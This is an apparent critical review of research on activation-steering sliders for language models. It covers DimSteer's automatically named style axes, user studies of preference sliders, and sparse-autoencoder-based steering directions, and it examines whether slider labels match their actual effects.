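Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people, who judged the emotional intensity and comprehensibility of text steered towards six emotions. Leaving aside other sources of variation, steering accounted for 62% of the variation in intensity ratings for disgust and 54% for fear, but only 4% for surprise. A developer who trusted the label "surprise" would therefore have shipped a slider that readers hardly noticed. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the weak effect, because the dataset had 5,839 comments expressing surprise and only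 814 expressing fear.

In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), five of the researchers compared pairs of texts and chose the one that expressed a named emotion more strongly. Their choices broadly agreed with GPT-4o's but showed smaller differences between steering methods. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) had three annotators rate content, fit to the context, emotional quality and naturalness, but a slider with the wrong label could score well on all four.

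Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, came closer to testing names when they evaluated how their writing tool DimSteer finds and names its axes. Eight annotators first listed the sliders they wanted for each prompt. On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the discovered names were close in meaning to one an annotator had requested. When the same analysis used embeddings of the finished texts instead of the model's activations, the figure was 38.4%.

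This result shows that people want controls with these names, but not that the sliders do what the names suggest. To test this, annotators saw texts from both ends of each axis along with its label, and they rated the label mostly or highly accurate 75.6% of the time. Chance could account for much of the reported 90.9% agreement, because any two ratings within one point of each other on a five-point scale count as agreeing. If 35% of ratings were 5, 40% were 4, 15% were 3, 7% were 2 and 3% were 1, two people who drew their ratings at random from that distribution would still agree 73% of the time.

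The method's results also depend on the model. On DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% of the names matched a request, because the main axes mostly reflected the structure of the text rather than its style.

### How DimSteer makes and names its sliders

DimSteer builds new sliders for each prompt in five steps.

1. It samples 30 drafts of up to 500 tokens from Qwen3.5-4B.
2. It averages the layer-21 activations over each draft and finds the three main principal components of the 30 averages.
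3. It sorts the drafts by their reading along each component and sends examples from both ends to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. That model returns a name of one or two words, identifies the end with more of the named quality, and adds a coherence score and a short reason. If necessary, DimSteer flips the direction so that moving the slider right means more of the quality.
4. It removes sliders whose names look like duplicates.
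5. When the user moves the sliders, it adds their directions at the current token while the model writes a new draft:

h' = h + ‖h‖ Σ αₖvₖ

Each strength αₖ runs from −1.5 to 1.5, so one slider at its limit adds a vector 1.5 times as long as the activation. Three sliders with perpendicular directions, all at their limits, together add a vector 2.6 times as long as the activation.

DimSteer filters out duplicate sliders by comparing their names rather than their effects. If two names share four consecutive letters, it keeps only the slider that explains more of the variation. A user could never see both "Directness" and "Politeness", because they share "ness", but "Warmth" and "Friendliness" would both pass the filter.

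A more serious weakness is that the names come from drafts written without steering, so they describe what an axis detects but may not describe what adding it does. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, the naming model read steered text, so the 75.6% figure doesn't directly apply to DimSteer. Mallavarapu and Gu checked steered text against the names when they chose layer 21, but the judge was the same Llama model that writes the names.

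If a slider is poor, the interface lets users read examples from both ends, compare the new draft with the original in a view that highlights the changes, or reset the slider. They can also type in a quality of their own. Llama then writes contrasting descriptions, and DimSteer computes a difference of means from them.

### The study of 16 writers

Mallavarapu and Gu had 16 people revise five drafts with DimSteer and the same five by typing instructions to the same model. Four tasks were the same for everyone, such as describing a thunderstorm or asking teammates to join an urgent call, and each person chose the fifth. Half the participants used DimSteer first. Mallavarapu and Gu told participants to rely on the sliders instead of written instructions when using DimSteer. The ratings in the table are medians on a seven-point scale.

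| Measure | Written instructions | DimSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success | 6 | 6 |
| Average minutes per task | 5.72 | 3.22 |

All 16 participants reported lower mental demand and frustration with DimSteer, and 15 reported lower effort. However, only 11 preferred it overall, nine felt more in control with it, and eight would choose it for their own writing. Several people wanted to combine sliders with written instructions, which the full tool allows.

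All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, but 15 said they wouldn't have thought of those changes when writing a prompt. Mallavarapu and Gu conclude that people can recognise a useful change more easily than they can think of it. Participants' comments support this. One who wanted "more seriousness" saw the "Formality" slider and recognised it as what they had meant.

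A smaller follow-up suggests that the 15-of-16 result overstates how unexpected the changes were. Eight other people saw the names of the sliders for the four shared tasks and marked the ones they would have thought of themselves, which they did in 50 of 96 judgements (52%). The main study asked for one overall rating, while the follow-up asked about each name. Both relied on people guessing, after seeing the names, what they would have thought of without them.

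### Unclear names and satisfied users

Participants gave a median rating of 5 out of 7 for whether the labels accurately described the changes. Their median rating for whether the sliders changed *only* what the labels described was 4.5, which was not reliably above the neutral rating of 4.

When a slider was unclear or didn't offer what they wanted, participants could look at the changes in a comparison view or make their own slider. Thirteen used the comparison view with DimSteer, nine of them throughout, and five made custom sliders. Mallavarapu and Gu take use of the comparison view as a sign that people were checking the labels. But 11 participants also used it when typing instructions, with no labels to check, so much of its use may be ordinary editing. The logs have no count of how often people ignored or reset a slider, which would be the simplest response to a bad one.

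An unclear name can even appeal to users. One participant wanted a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, couldn't think how to describe that, and liked the "Dissonance" slider. Someone else might expect the same slider to add clashing sounds or contradictory imagery. The name helped the participant, but that isn't evidence of what the direction does to the text.

A successful user study can't establish that an axis is clean, because a side effect may suit the task. If the "Urgency" slider also shortens a message about a production crash, the writer will probably be pleased and may never notice that it controls two things. The problem would appear only when someone wanted a long, urgent letter. Participants also gave one rating for all the sliders together, so a few good ones could hide a bad one. And for the four shared tasks everyone used the same 12 sliders, so adding participants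 would provide little evidence about the sliders DimSteer makes for other prompts.

The comparison with written instructions doesn't isolate the effect of the discovery method either, because sliders that a designer chose in advance might have saved just as much effort. In the follow-up, people chose DimSteer's set of names over a set from GPT-5.6-luna in 21 of 32 comparisons, but they saw only the names and didn't use the sliders. Mallavarapu and Gu list an independent check of the labels and blind ratings of the finished drafts as future work.

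### Three ways to set a preference

Even when the label is accurate, a user has to translate a preference into a position on the slider. Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of doing this in *Steerable Chatbots*. They trained linear probes on replies written by GPT-4o to get directions for preferences such as budget versus luxury and touristy versus hipster, then added these directions to Gemma-2-9B's activations.

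- With SELECT, users set a slider between −100 and 100 and could move it at any time.
- With CALIBRATE, they compared pairs of replies before the conversation, and the software moved the strengths of the two replies towards the one they preferred. It then fixed the strength at the midpoint.
- With LEARN, they just chatted. The software estimated how dissatisfied each message was and which way the user wanted to go, then adjusted the strength and displayed it.

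Fourteen people rated their own preferences, then used each interface and an unsteered chatbot, PROMPT, for a different task, such as choosing a gift or planning a trip to Paris. Bo and colleagues measured the preference expressed in each reply by comparing the reply with Yelp reviews for the two poles, such as reviews of cheap and expensive businesses for cost.

| Measure | PROMPT | SELECT | CALIBRATE | LEARN |
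|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of strength with expressed preference | – | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Correlation of user's stated preference with expressed preference | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Strength on the user's side of neutral | – | 86% | 86% | 57% |
| Average error in strength, in points | – | 27.8 | 41.4 | 50.1 |
| Number of users who rated it most likely to be used again | – | 6 | 3 | 5 |

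CALIBRATE's replies matched users' stated preferences best, but the steering strength it chose had almost no relation to the preferences the replies expressed. The match therefore probably came from what people typed, not from the steering. One participant's calibration ended at −75, a strong preference for budget options, but he then asked for diamond studs and designer brands. The procedure is also coarse. If each answer halves the gap between the two strengths, two rounds can end only at −75, −25, 25 or 75.

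With SELECT, about two of the 14 people set the slider on a different side from the preference they had just reported. Many participants changed their minds during the tasks, but Bo and colleagues used the first setting for this measure, so later changes can't explain the mismatch. Some users may have misunderstood the scale. One participant said that a person and a chatbot probably define the same word differently, and that answering CALIBRATE's questions avoided this problem. Another found LEARN's percentages overwhelming and ignored them.

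LEARN also shows how a label can misdescribe a person. When a user said they disliked crowds and loved coffee, the software displayed "hipster 55%". Avoiding crowds points away from the "touristy" end of the scale, but the only other label was "hipster". One participant said she felt judged when a chatbot inferred a preference she didn't have.

The correlations are less certain than their p-values suggest because they treat each chatbot message as a separate data point, although many came from the same person. The comparisons with PROMPT are also only a rough guide, since everyone used PROMPT first and so had practice before trying the steered versions. SELECT's average ratings were about the same as PROMPT's, although its steering strengths were closest to what users had said they wanted. CALIBRATE scored higher than PROMPT for satisfaction and for how well people expected it to remember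 their preferences. Each participant's favourite steered interface was rated higher than PROMPT on every measure, but picking the best of three noisy ratings favours steering.

Bo and colleagues tested whether people could use a preference slider, but assumed the names of its ends were accurate. Their Yelp measure can show that replies became more like reviews of expensive businesses, but not whether a user would call the change "luxury".

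### Directions with a list of parts

In *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders*, Gerlach (2026) built each direction from a few entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and listed the words that each entry makes more likely, so that people can see what the direction is made of.

The method starts with contrasting texts and scores every entry by

score = (μ₊ − μ₋)/μ₊ × f₊ᵇ

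where μ₊ and μ₋ are its average activity in texts with and without the concept, and f₊ is the share of texts with the concept in which it is active. Suppose a common entry is active in 80% of these texts, with averages of 2 and 1, while a rare one is active in 10% and never in the other texts. With b = 1, the common entry scores 0.40 and the rare one 0.10. With b = 0.05, they score 0.49 and 0.89, so a small b favours rare entries that distinguish the two groups well.

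Gerlach then multiplied each leading entry's direction by the model's output weights to find the five words it promotes most. GPT-5.2 used these lists to discard irrelevant or repeated entries and rank the rest. The final direction is a weighted sum of the remaining entries. One part of the "joy" direction promotes "happy" and its Spanish equivalent "feliz", and another promotes "glad", "flattered" and "thank". A user could guess from these words that the slider may make text more grateful as well as happier.

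The selection still depends on a model's judgement. In early trials, a permissive prompt led GPT-5.2 to accept weak entries by inventing strange contexts where their words could fit the concept. The word lists also cover only the direct path from the direction to the output, but Gerlach steered Gemma-2-9B at layer 31 of 42, so the 11 later layers could change the effect.

### What inspection revealed

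The clearest side effect came from a direction for positive sentiment, computed as a difference of means from Yelp restaurant reviews. The 50 words it promoted most included "delicious" and "tasty" as well as "excellent" and "great". With strong steering, the model described a colour through the smell of freshly baked bread and called a meaningful life a "perfect recipe". Researchers had already found this food bias in generated text, so inspecting the promoted words helped explain a known fault in this case.

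Gerlach rebuilt the direction from autoencoder entries and told GPT-5.2 to reject any related to food. The food words disappeared from the top of the word list, and the text about the colour no longer mentioned bread. But the language of restaurant reviews remained. The new list was full of variants of "recommend", and the steered answer about a meaningful life contained the odd phrase "highly recommend", which someone reading the list could have predicted.

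The two directions came from different methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each part. A better comparison would use Gerlach's method with and without the food entries. The evidence is also only a few example texts, with no count of how often food appeared.

The thesis also bears on the dispute over autoencoder labels. For only 31 of 500 AxBench concepts, Gerlach's method selected the dictionary entry the concept was named after. Gerlach takes this as evidence that a description of what activates an entry is a poor guide to what the entry does when amplified. The low overlap alone doesn't prove this, since the ranking or GPT-5.2 could have rejected entries that steer well, but the steering scores support it. The original entries scored 0.140 on AxBench, and Gerlach's directions scored 0.351. Gerlach's directions also scored more than twice as high as a difference of means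 at the same layer, though far below prompting.

A different problem with the emotion sliders is that they can add phrases that mention an emotion without conveying much of it. With the "surprise" slider on, the model wrote that a coffee shop was "buzzing with the surprise of a Tuesday afternoon rush", and a classifier gave the text 0.96 out of 1 for surprise. A "fear" letter to the writer's parents mentioned the "scary heights" they had climbed, and scored 0.98. Choosing entries by the words they promote naturally carries this risk. "Mentions fear" might be a more accurate label than "fear", and blind raters could help decide between them.

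Gerlach also found that the strength setting is a poor predictor of how emotional a particular text will be. At intermediate settings, most texts scored close to 0 or 1. Turning up the slider raised the average mainly by increasing the share of texts that scored close to 1. The classifier may exaggerate this split, but Gerlach saw the same pattern when reading the texts. An average of 0.5 may therefore mean that half the drafts are joyful and half are neutral. Even if the label is accurate, a user who moves such a slider to the middle and generates one draft can't predict which kind they will get. Showing several drafts at each setting would let users see this variation.
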